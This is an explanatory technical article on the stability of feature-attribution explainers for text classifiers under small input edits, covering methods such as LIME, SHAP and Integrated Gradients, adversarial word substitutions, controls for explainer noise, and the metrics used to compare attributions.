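# How stable feature-attribution explanations are under small input changes, and how model size and text length affect them

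## What is a feature attribution, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each word or token in a text contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The method that computes the scores is called an explainer. An attribution is stable if it changes little after a small, harmless change to the text, such as fixing a typo. Many attributions are unstable, and researchers disagree about whether larger models and longer texts make them less stable.

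*ferret* (2022), a software library for running explainers side by side, uses the film review "Great movie for a great nap!" as an example. The review is an insult, but the classifier labels it Positive with a probability of 0.92. The simplest way to find out which words are responsible is to delete them one at a time and see how far the probability falls. The numbers below are made up to illustrate such a result. The last column is for the same review with "film" in place of "movie", assuming the swap leaves the prediction at 0.92.

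| Word | Probability without it | Score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| movie / film | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| for | 0.93 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| a | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| great | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| nap | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| ! | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The scores suggest that praise words outweigh the joke. But an edit changed the top-ranked word from the second "great" to the first without changing the label or its probability.

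### From text to prediction

The models here are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks), and the network represents each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding. In every layer, an attention mechanism mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. A "larger" model has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

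Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort language models by architecture. An encoder model such as BERT is pretrained to fill in hidden words, and each token draws on the whole text in both directions. In a decoder model such as Llama, which is pretrained to predict the next token, each token draws only on the tokens before it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists BERT-base with 110 million parameters and 12 layers, BERT-large with 340 million and 24, and the decoder Llama-3.2-3B with 3 billion and 28. The two BERTs share a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, while Llama's has 128,256. Different model families can therefore split the same review into different tokens, and then their attribution scores can't be matched one to one.

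Developers usually turn an encoder into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, did this by adding one linear layer on top, with one output per class. A decoder can classify without a new layer if the experimenter prompts it for a label and reads off the probability of each label as the next token.

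The raw output for a class is its logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Attribution methods can explain either quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution on the logit, whereas *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, uses the probability. The choice can change how the words rank. In the table, which uses probabilities, the first "Great" (0.11) has about twice the effect of "nap" (−0.05). With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the same deletions give 0.99 for "Great" and −1.03 for "nap". "Nap" now has the slightly larger effect, because deleting it raises a probability that is already near 1 and can't rise much further.

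### How the explainers get their scores

The table uses leave-one-out occlusion, which removes a token, runs the model again, and records the drop. Removing a token may mean deleting it or replacing it with a neutral one, and the two can give different scores. Redundancy is a deeper problem. If either "great" is enough by itself to produce the Positive label, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they decide the outcome.

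LIME generates random variants of the text with different subsets of words deleted, gets the model's probability for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Variants closer to the original count for more in the fit, and each word's weight in the linear model is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues' version treats a text as a bag of words, so a word that occurs twice gets a single score, and it lets the user cap the number of words in the explanation. The quality of the fit depends on the model being explained being roughly linear near the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where it is highly non-linear, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

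SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one and noting how much the output moves when word *i* arrives. The movement depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

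Here *F* is the set of all words, *S* is a subset without word *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output when it has only the words in *S*. Each of the two redundant "greats" arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit instead of none. Calculating these values exactly requires the model's expected output for every subset. Seven tokens have 128 subsets, which is manageable, but the number doubles with every further token. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of subsets with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights. The paper also described faster variants for particular kinds of model, so two experiments that both report "SHAP" may have used different algorithms.

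The remaining explainers use the network's internals. The gradient measures how fast the output would change as each number in a token's embedding changes. Input times gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products to get one score per token. This takes little compute, but it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even though the input is the whole reason that the output is 1.

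Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*. For text the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The score of input number *i* is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and in the example it comes to 1, as it should. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

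Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until all of it reaches the tokens. The total relevance is meant to stay the same throughout. In transformers, the attention heads and the layers that rescale activations don't preserve this total, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) restores it by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants. LRP is therefore a family of rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

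Grad-CAM comes from image recognition. It takes the activations of one layer, weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score, and sums the channels at every position, which in text means at every token.

The last candidate is the attention weights. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) tests both the raw weights and attention rollout, which combines them across all heads and layers. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) cites Jain and Wallace's finding that different attention patterns can yield equivalent predictions. Raw weights also have no sign, so they cannot show that "nap" counts against the label.

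Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model that someone else hosts, provided it returns probabilities. The other methods need gradients, activations or attention weights. LIME and the sampled forms of SHAP use random sampling. Methods without sampling return the same scores on every run, apart from rounding.

Explainers often disagree. *ferret* ran six of them on the nap review and got six different lists. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, with six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of credit rather than from error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and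 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Disagreement between explainers is different from instability, which concerns one explainer on one model.

### Stability, and what it is not

Given a model *f* and a text *x*, an explainer produces an attribution φ(*f*, *x*). The explainer is stable at *x* if φ(*f*, *x′*) is close to φ(*f*, *x*) for every text *x′* that is close to *x* and gets the same prediction. This definition doesn't specify which texts count as close or how to measure the distance between two attributions.

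"The same prediction" is also ambiguous, because most classifiers can keep their label while their confidence changes. If an edit lowers the review's probability of being Positive from 0.92 to 0.61, the label is still Positive. But if the baseline output is unchanged, the Integrated Gradients scores for that probability must add up to 0.31 less, so at least some of them must change. A test that checks only the label will count this as instability, even though the attribution has correctly followed a change in the model's output.

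Some explainers sample at random. Two runs of LIME on the same review, for example, will give somewhat different scores because they use different random variants of the text. This variation, called explainer noise, mixes with the effect of an edit when we compare two texts.

Researchers use the terms in this area inconsistently. In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found the same idea under the names stability, robustness and continuity. They chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model, and their definition also covers deliberate attacks and changes to the model. "Consistency" is more confusing because it refers to different ideas. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean that repeated runs on the same input agree. Mersha and colleagues use it when comparing models trained from different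 random seeds, and Lundberg and Lee use it for the axiom that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually used. A common test removes the top-ranked words first and counts how many must go before the prediction changes. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran this test on a BERT classifier of film reviews. On average, they had to remove 10% of the tokens with SHAP's ranking, 39% with Integrated Gradients, and 58% with a random ranking. The test doesn't compare attributions for two versions of a text, so it cannot detect instability. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since an explainer that always gives the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 is perfectly stable but reveals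 nothing about what the model used.

An attribution is plausible if it agrees with people's judgment of which words matter. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measure this by the overlap between high-scoring tokens and the phrases that annotators marked as reasons for the label. In their trial on film reviews, SHAP scored highest on plausibility and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, scored highest on faithfulness. A faithful attribution can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and the words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The explainer was not at fault, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

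### Changing the text and retraining the model

Stability here concerns changes to the text while the model stays fixed. One can also keep the text fixed and retrain the model, as Zafar and colleagues did with four encoders on four datasets. They trained each classifier twice on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. The two versions agreed on the vast majority of predictions, and the researchers compared attributions only for texts where they agreed. They took the top quarter of the tokens from each attribution and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 65% for SHAP and 56% for Integrated Gradients, and 56% means that the two sets share about seven in ten of their tokens. When they compared a trained classifier with one whose top layers still had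 random values, the overlap fell to 29% for SHAP but only to 50% for Integrated Gradients.

The second comparison is a problem for Integrated Gradients, since training the top layers seems to have so little effect on its ranking. The first is harder to interpret. Zafar and colleagues treat the two trained classifiers as nearly equivalent functions and appeal to the principle that equivalent functions should get equal attributions. But Sundararajan and colleagues, who formulated that principle, require equal outputs on all inputs. Two classifiers can agree on the label of nearly every test review and still respond differently when words are removed, which is what SHAP measures. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require separately trained models to have matching attributions, on the grounds that different models may reach the same prediction in different ways. That seems right, and it is why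 retraining results are weak evidence about stability under edits. When only the text is edited, the model stays the same, so a difference between models can't explain a change in the attributions.

### Why stability matters, and where it ranks

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Attributions are used for both purposes, and instability makes them less useful for each. A developer debugging a classifier looks for words like "Posting" that should not affect the prediction. If a typo can change the top-ranked word, the developer may fix something that wasn't broken, or miss the real fault because it ranked fifth in the version they saw. An auditor who reads a hundred explained decisions to draw conclusions about thousands of unread ones needs similar cases to have similar explanations. The person who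 receives an explanation is the least able to notice a problem, since they normally see only one text and one explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

Their review suggests that stability gets less attention than faithfulness. It draws on 362 publications that proposed measures of explanation quality, and sorts the measures into 41 groups under seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their word for faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity has the most groups, with 18 aimed directly at it. The most common fidelity test that perturbs the input has 75 references, while the basic test of continuity, which compares explanations of neighbouring inputs, has 19. These figures count proposals, not how often people use the measures.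 Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners in doubt to put fidelity first. They also note that few of the measures come with a threshold for what counts as good, so a stability score is mainly useful for comparison with other scores from the same test.

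## How is the text changed to test an attribution?

A stability test compares the attributions of two nearly identical texts. It has six steps:

1. Run the explainer on the original text.
2. Make a perturbation, a small change such as a typo, a synonym or a deleted word.
3. Run the model on the new text, and discard the text if the label has changed.
4. Run the same explainer on the new text.
5. Match each word of the original with its counterpart in the new text.
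6. Compare the two lists, by the sizes of the scores or by the order in which they place the words.

Researchers repeat this for hundreds of texts and average the results. Most steps involve a choice that can make the same explainer look stable or unstable.

Most studies check only whether the label stays the same after the text is changed. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes a film review in which three word swaps turn "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier labels every version Negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57, so the attribution should change too.

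### The first tests, on images

The test comes from image recognition, where an attribution scores pixels instead of words and researchers display it as a "saliency map" laid over the picture. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and explained each label with three methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Then they changed the pixel values by at most 8 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, which is too small a change for a person to see.

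The simplest version moved every pixel value up or down at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards with each of the three methods. In the other versions, a program adjusted the image step by step to change the saliency map as much as possible without changing the label, which had a much larger effect. For an image of a trailer truck, the program moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, and the classifier still labelled the image as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated.

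The 30% figure overstates how much the random changes visibly alter the maps. Neighbouring pixels are almost interchangeable, so most of the top 1,000 pixels can change while the map still highlights the same object. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Words are less interchangeable than pixels, so this result is weak evidence of how random edits affect explanations for text.

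They also did not conclude that the explainers were broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input. If that sensitivity changes sharply between two nearby pictures, two very different maps can both be correct. On this view, the explainer is accurately measuring a fragile network.

### Why text is harder

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. One could add a small amount to the word's embedding, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any word, as Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*. The smallest possible edit to the text itself is a single character, and even that can change a word's meaning, as when "glory" becomes "gory".

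Most researchers therefore replace words with synonyms that a program picks from a dictionary or a table of similar words. The replacements are often poor. When Atmakuri and colleagues used WordNet, a large database of English words, "last year's taxes" became "endure year's taxes", because "last" can also be a verb. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) illustrates synonym replacement with a review that praises an "artful intelligent film", where "artful" becomes a misspelt "disingenuous", which is closer to an insult.

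The most striking examples of instability can have the same problem. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) opens with a news item about Romania offering a site for an American air base. After a few word substitutions, the correlation between the old and new attributions is −0.07, so they are essentially unrelated, while the model's confidence only falls from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the substitutions replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different politician, so a reader would not call the two texts equivalent.

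Researchers use several filters to catch such cases. They require the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, or choose it using word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Many also use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a vector, and reject an edit if the vectors of the two versions are too far apart. Many changes in meaning still get past these filters. A later paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), used a language model to suggest words that fit the context. One edit changed the sports headline "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers". The encoder gave the two versions a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, even though the new headline sets Ben Roethlisberger, the Steelers' quarterback, against his own team.

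That later paper also has a sensible proposal for comparing edits of different sizes, which is to divide the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde s}\frac{d\big[A(\tilde s),A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde s,s)}$$

Here *s* is the original text, *s̃* is an edited version with the same label, *A* is the attribution, *d* is the distance between two attributions, and *d*ₛ is the distance between two texts. A high *k* means that a small edit caused a large change in the attribution. For the sentence "press the delete key", replacing "press" with "hit" gives a *k* of 30. An older method replaced "press" with "newspaper", which gives only 1.1 because the attribution changed less and the edited text was further from the original. When the two texts are very similar, the denominator is so small that minor errors in it change *k* a lot. The encoder's similarity for the "hit"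 version is 0.98, so the text distance is about 0.02, and an error of 0.01 in that similarity could double *k* or cut it by a third.

### Random edits and searched-for edits

Researchers mainly choose edits at random or by search. A random edit replaces a randomly chosen word with a randomly chosen substitute, and the average over many such edits estimates how an explainer ordinarily behaves. In a search, a program tries many permitted substitutes, drops those that change the label, and keeps the one that changes the attribution most, which estimates the worst case. No search can try every possible edit, so the true worst case may be worse than the reported one. For example, Ivankay and colleagues' later method found higher values of *k* than their earlier one for almost all the models, explainers and datasets they tried.

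The relevant estimate depends on who might change the text. A company that wants to hide what its model relies on could search for a wording that produces an innocent-looking explanation. Users' typos are closer to random edits, so a developer who is worried about typos can learn little from the results of such a search about how often they will see a misleading attribution.

The first paper by Ivankay and colleagues has one of the broadest comparisons of the two, with five datasets ranging from short film reviews to real and fake news articles averaging 919 words. On each dataset they trained six classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant with more pretraining) and three older kinds of network. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights as explainers. The search could replace up to 40% of the words, with 15 candidate substitutes for each. It lowered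 the correlation between the old and new attributions more than random edits did for every dataset, model and explainer. With the two gradient-based explainers, no type of classifier was clearly more stable than the others.

They also ran two half-random versions. In one, they picked the words at random but searched for the best substitutes, which worked almost as well as the full search. In the other, they picked the words carefully but the substitutes at random, which did only slightly better than fully random edits. So most of the effect came from searching among the 15 substitutes. Edits found for one model and explainer also changed the attributions of other models and explainers more than random edits did. One possible reason is that some of these edits changed the text's meaning, which would affect any model.

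In the same year, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Can We Really Trust Explanations?*) used edits found by search to rank five explainers. They took 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words from each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). The classifiers were BERT-base and an older recurrent network. They replaced one, two or three words in each text, usually starting with the words that mattered most to the prediction, but in one variation taking the words in random order. The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2 with one word replaced. A rank correlation of 1 means that the words' order of importance did not change.

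| Explainer | Rank correlation, important words first | Rank correlation, random order | Top-five words kept, important words first | Top-five words kept, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 3.45 | 3.89 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.76 | 3.14 | 3.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.65 | 2.92 | 3.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.48 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 3.20 |

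SmoothGrad averages gradient scores over several copies of the input with random noise added. LIME ranked first and input times gradient last, and Yang and colleagues found the same order with the other classifier and dataset. The "random order" columns do not describe ordinary behaviour, because the program still searched for the most damaging substitute. Ivankay and colleagues' half-random versions suggest that this search causes most of the damage, so a fully random edit would probably have changed the attributions less.

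The edits never changed the model's prediction, but they sometimes changed the text's meaning. Yang and colleagues asked four postgraduates to rate how similar the edited texts were to the originals, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For BERT on SST-2, the average rating was about 2.7 with one word replaced and between 2.1 and 2.3 with three words replaced. Replacing more words changed the attributions more, but it also changed the meaning more, so the one-word results are better evidence about stability.

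Counting edits in words also makes texts of different lengths hard to compare, because one replaced word is 10% of a ten-word sentence but 1% of a hundred-word review. With one replaced word, the BERT correlations were higher on IMDB than on SST-2 for all five explainers (0.92 against 0.80 for LIME), possibly because the edit changed a smaller share of the text. Other researchers limit the share of words changed instead. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, report that the rank correlation fell by over 20% when their search had changed less than 10% of the words on average.

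### Typos, synonyms and masks

Marjanović and colleagues compared seven kinds of artificial error. Three changed single characters by inserting a random letter, replacing a character with a random letter, or replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard ("artdul" for "artful"). A fourth replaced letters with digits and symbols ("@r7fu1"). The other three replaced whole words with a synonym, a mask token (the placeholder that BERT learns to fill in during pretraining) or a token that stands for an unknown word.

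They applied these to three datasets of film reviews, tweets and hateful posts. The models were three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and two decoders (GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M), all with 350 million parameters or fewer. All four explainers used gradients. The researchers changed between 5% and 95% of the words, choosing them at random, by the model's gradients, or by starting with those that people had marked as important.

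Synonyms and keyboard typos usually did the least harm to the models' accuracy and to the plausibility of the attributions, while masking usually did the most. To measure stability, Marjanović and colleagues correlated the original attribution with the one after 5% of the words had changed. Synonyms had little effect here too, but the most disruptive noise was masking for ELECTRA and digits and symbols for BERT. Integrated Gradients was the most stable explainer for the three encoders. SmoothGrad was the most stable for GPT-2 and, on most kinds of noise, among the most stable for OPT.

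This is encouraging for anyone worried about everyday typos, but the stability scores are probably too high in some cases and too low in others. The program edited a text only if the chosen share came to at least one word, so at 5% it left texts of fewer than 20 words unchanged. If those texts stayed in the average, they raised it. Only about 16% of the words in the film reviews and 18% in the tweets had a usable synonym, so at the higher noise levels the synonym versions had the advantage of containing fewer edits than the others. Masking scores are probably too low because the stability score does not require the label to stay the same. Masking often changes the prediction, and a good attribution should then change as well.

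### Why the test needs an unedited text

Random variation in an explainer's output can look like the effect of an edit. *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (Bansal, 2020) shows three different LIME explanations of the same photograph of a match, produced by changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. A stability test of an explainer that samples at random therefore needs a control, in which the researcher runs the explainer twice on the same text and measures the change.

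Burger, Chen and Le included this control in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023). They trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets and explained the predictions with LIME. The table shows the average change in rank among the top five words for the IMDB reviews. The three searches used different measures of the change to be maximised.

| Edit | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
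|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.92 | 5.66 | 5.90 |
| Random | 5.90 | 6.80 | 7.33 |
| Search, by the average position of the scores in the text | 3.94 | 4.92 | 6.08 |
| Search, by score distance | 9.07 | 8.76 | 9.96 |
| Search, by rank-biased overlap | 10.43 | 11.44 | 12.65 |

Without the first row, a reader would conclude that random edits to a review shift BERT's top words by 6.80 ranks. But rerunning LIME on the same review already shifts them by 5.66. The share of the top five words that stay in the top five tells a similar story: 83% with no edit, 80% with random edits, and 72% with the most effective search. Most of the apparent instability under random edits is explainer noise. (The amount of noise also depends on how long the text is and how many samples LIME takes.)

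The edits still seem to matter, since random edits produced a larger change than no edit for all three models on all three datasets, which is unlikely to be luck. The size of the effect is less certain. Subtracting 5.66 from 6.80 gives 1.14 ranks, but this may be too low because the noise and the edit can move a word in opposite directions and partly cancel out. For two of the models, the search by average position produced less change than no edit. Burger and colleagues explain that this search tended to reach its goal after very few edits, which accounts for a small change but not for one smaller than with no edit. Differences of about one rank in this table may therefore be partly due to chance or a difference in set-up.

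The control for the edits found by search should also be stricter. The search runs LIME on each candidate text and keeps the explanation that differs most from the original. Even if the edits had no effect, the largest of many noisy changes would be bigger than a typical one. A fair comparison would be to rerun LIME on the unedited text as many times as the search did and keep the largest change. Without that, we can't tell how much of the gap between 5.66 and 11.44 comes from the edits and how much from selecting the largest change.

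Noise also affects how we should read earlier results. Sinha and colleagues gave LIME only 500 samples per text. Burger and colleagues, who used 4,500 for IMDB, argue that so few samples greatly exaggerate LIME's instability. Yang and colleagues did not include an unedited control either. Noise probably doesn't change their ranking, because it makes LIME look less stable and LIME still ranked first.

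### Editing the words that matter

If the edit changes the word that the prediction depends on, the attribution should change too. Suppose a model labels a review Positive because of "gorgeous", and the tester misspells that word. The model may no longer recognise it and may rely on "high-spirited" instead. In that case, an attribution that moves its top score from "gorgeous" to "high-spirited" is correct.

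In an experiment by Atmakuri and colleagues, measured stability depended heavily on how the text was changed. They explained a RoBERTa classifier's predictions on 872 film-review sentences with Integrated Gradients, and counted an edit as successful if the predicted label stayed the same but the attribution changed by more than a set threshold. Misspelling the highest-scoring words, 1.8 per sentence on average, succeeded for 86% of the sentences. Deleting the single lowest-scoring word succeeded for about 7%. Integrated Gradients therefore looks very unstable under the first test and stable under the second. The tests also used different kinds of edit, but Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the importance of the edited words explains both results.

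Many searches have this problem built in. Those of Sinha and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues both start with the words whose removal changes the prediction most, which are the words that any good explainer should rank highly. Yang and colleagues' example replaces "fine" in "its fine acting" with "terrific" or "refined". The argument that a synonym should inherit the score of the word it replaces assumes that the model treats the two words alike, which the test doesn't check.

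Burger and colleagues avoid the problem by barring their program from editing the top-ranked words and requiring that those words still appear in the new explanation. In their main example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and a classifier diagnoses peptic ulcers. The program changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently". The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint" fell from third place to eleventh. This is much better evidence of instability than a drop caused by editing "joint" itself, although a single LIME example still includes some noise.

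### Matching the words

Before comparing two attributions, the tester has to match the scores in one list to those in the other. Matching them by position works if every edit replaces one word with one word. It fails after a deletion, because every later word moves up by one place.

The review "Great movie for a great nap!" from the previous section had the made-up scores 0.11, 0.01, −0.01, 0.00, 0.14, −0.05 and 0.03. Suppose we delete "a", which scored 0.00, and no other score changes. If we compare the scores word by word, there is no difference, so the attribution is perfectly stable. If we compare them by position, we compare "a" (0.00) with "great" (0.14), "great" with "nap" (−0.05), and "nap" with the exclamation mark (0.03). The average difference over the six positions is 0.07, while the average size of the original scores is only 0.05. The tester would therefore report a drastic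 change even though every remaining word kept its score. The earlier the deleted word is in the text, the more words are compared with the wrong ones.

To keep the number of words the same, Ivankay and colleagues forbid insertions and deletions in their first paper. Marjanović and colleagues join the parts of a longer synonym with hyphens so that it still counts as one word. But even a one-for-one replacement can change the number of tokens, because a tokenizer may split a rare or misspelt word into several pieces. The tester then has to merge the pieces' scores before comparing words. Sinha and colleagues tried averaging the scores and keeping the one with the largest absolute value, and preferred the second method. If a word's pieces score 0.14 and −0.10, the average is 0.02, which makes the word look unimportant, while the second method gives 0.14. Adding the scores, which gives 0.04,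 would be more natural for Integrated Gradients, because its scores are supposed to add up to the change in the model's output.

LIME for text has its own matching problem because it gives one score to each distinct word. If an edit replaces "gets" with "becomes", "gets" disappears from the list and "becomes" appears, and many formulas for comparing ranked lists can't handle lists with different members. If the substitute already occurs in the text, the list also becomes shorter. This happened in one of Burger and colleagues' examples, a tweet from a hate-speech dataset that contained both "thinking" and "think". Their program changed "think" to "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. They present this as a successful manipulation of the explanation, but some of the rise may come from merging two words into one, since LIME now had a single entry for both occurrences and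 deleted them together in its samples.

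## How are two attributions compared, and how much does the formula decide?

The last step of a stability test turns two lists of scores into a single number. Researchers use many formulas for this, and the choice of formula can determine whether an explainer looks stable. The examples below use these made-up scores for a five-word text.

| Word | Score before the edit | Score after the edit | Rank before | Rank after |
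|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

The edit more than halved B's score, which put B behind C, and hardly changed the other scores. The next table gives the results of the main formulas. Its last column uses the same scores multiplied by ten, because explainers differ in the scale of their scores.

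| Measure | Result | Result with all scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.114 | 1.14 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top two words | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Does the top word flip? | No | No |

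No change corresponds to 0 for the two distances and 1 for the correlations and overlaps. A researcher who checked only the top word would call this attribution perfectly stable, but one who compared the top two would call it unstable.

### Comparing the sizes of the scores

The simplest score distance is the mean absolute difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')\right|$$

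Here *n* is the number of words, and φ*ᵢ*(*x*) and φ*ᵢ*(*x′*) are the scores of word *i* before and after the edit. In the example, the differences are 0.02, 0.11, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.034. Researchers then average over many texts, as the 2025 encoder study does with its own version, the mean average difference (MAD). The Euclidean distance squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives large changes more influence. B, whose score changes by 0.11, accounts for 65% of the mean difference but 92% of the sum of squares.

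A difference of 0.034 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the scores usually are. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, which can't exceed 1 for a probability but may be 10 for a logit. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) gives this as a reason such distances are hard to compare across explainers. They are hard to compare across models for the same reason. If one model's logits are twice as large as another's, its logit attributions will probably be larger too, and so will the differences between them, even if the words keep the same relative importance.

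Text length also affects the scale. Attention weights sum to 1 across a text, so they average 0.1 per word in a text of ten words and 0.005 in a text of 200. If every weight changes by a tenth of its value, the mean difference is 0.01 for the short text and 0.0005 for the long one. The long text looks twenty times more stable, although both attributions changed by the same proportion.

One remedy is to divide the total difference by the total size of the original scores. In the example this gives 0.17/0.78, or about 0.22, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Another is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them. It gives 0.97 here, even though the edit halved the second word's score, because A's large and steady score dominates the calculation.

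### Allowing for the size of the edit

A bigger edit will usually change the attribution more. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore divided the change in the attribution by the change in the input:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

*N*(*x*) is a set of inputs close to *x*, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance. This is the local Lipschitz ratio. It compares only nearby inputs because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different ones. Ivankay and colleagues' *k*, from the previous section, applies the same idea to text. If the two five-word texts were 0.05 apart, the ratio would be 0.114/0.05, or about 2.3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no universal limit for an acceptable ratio and used it only to compare explainers.

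The ratio can grow without limit for some common networks. Many of these use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If a network contains only ReLUs and linear layers, its gradient is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the region's edge. Two inputs on opposite sides of an edge can be arbitrarily close, so the denominator can shrink towards zero while the numerator stays the same.

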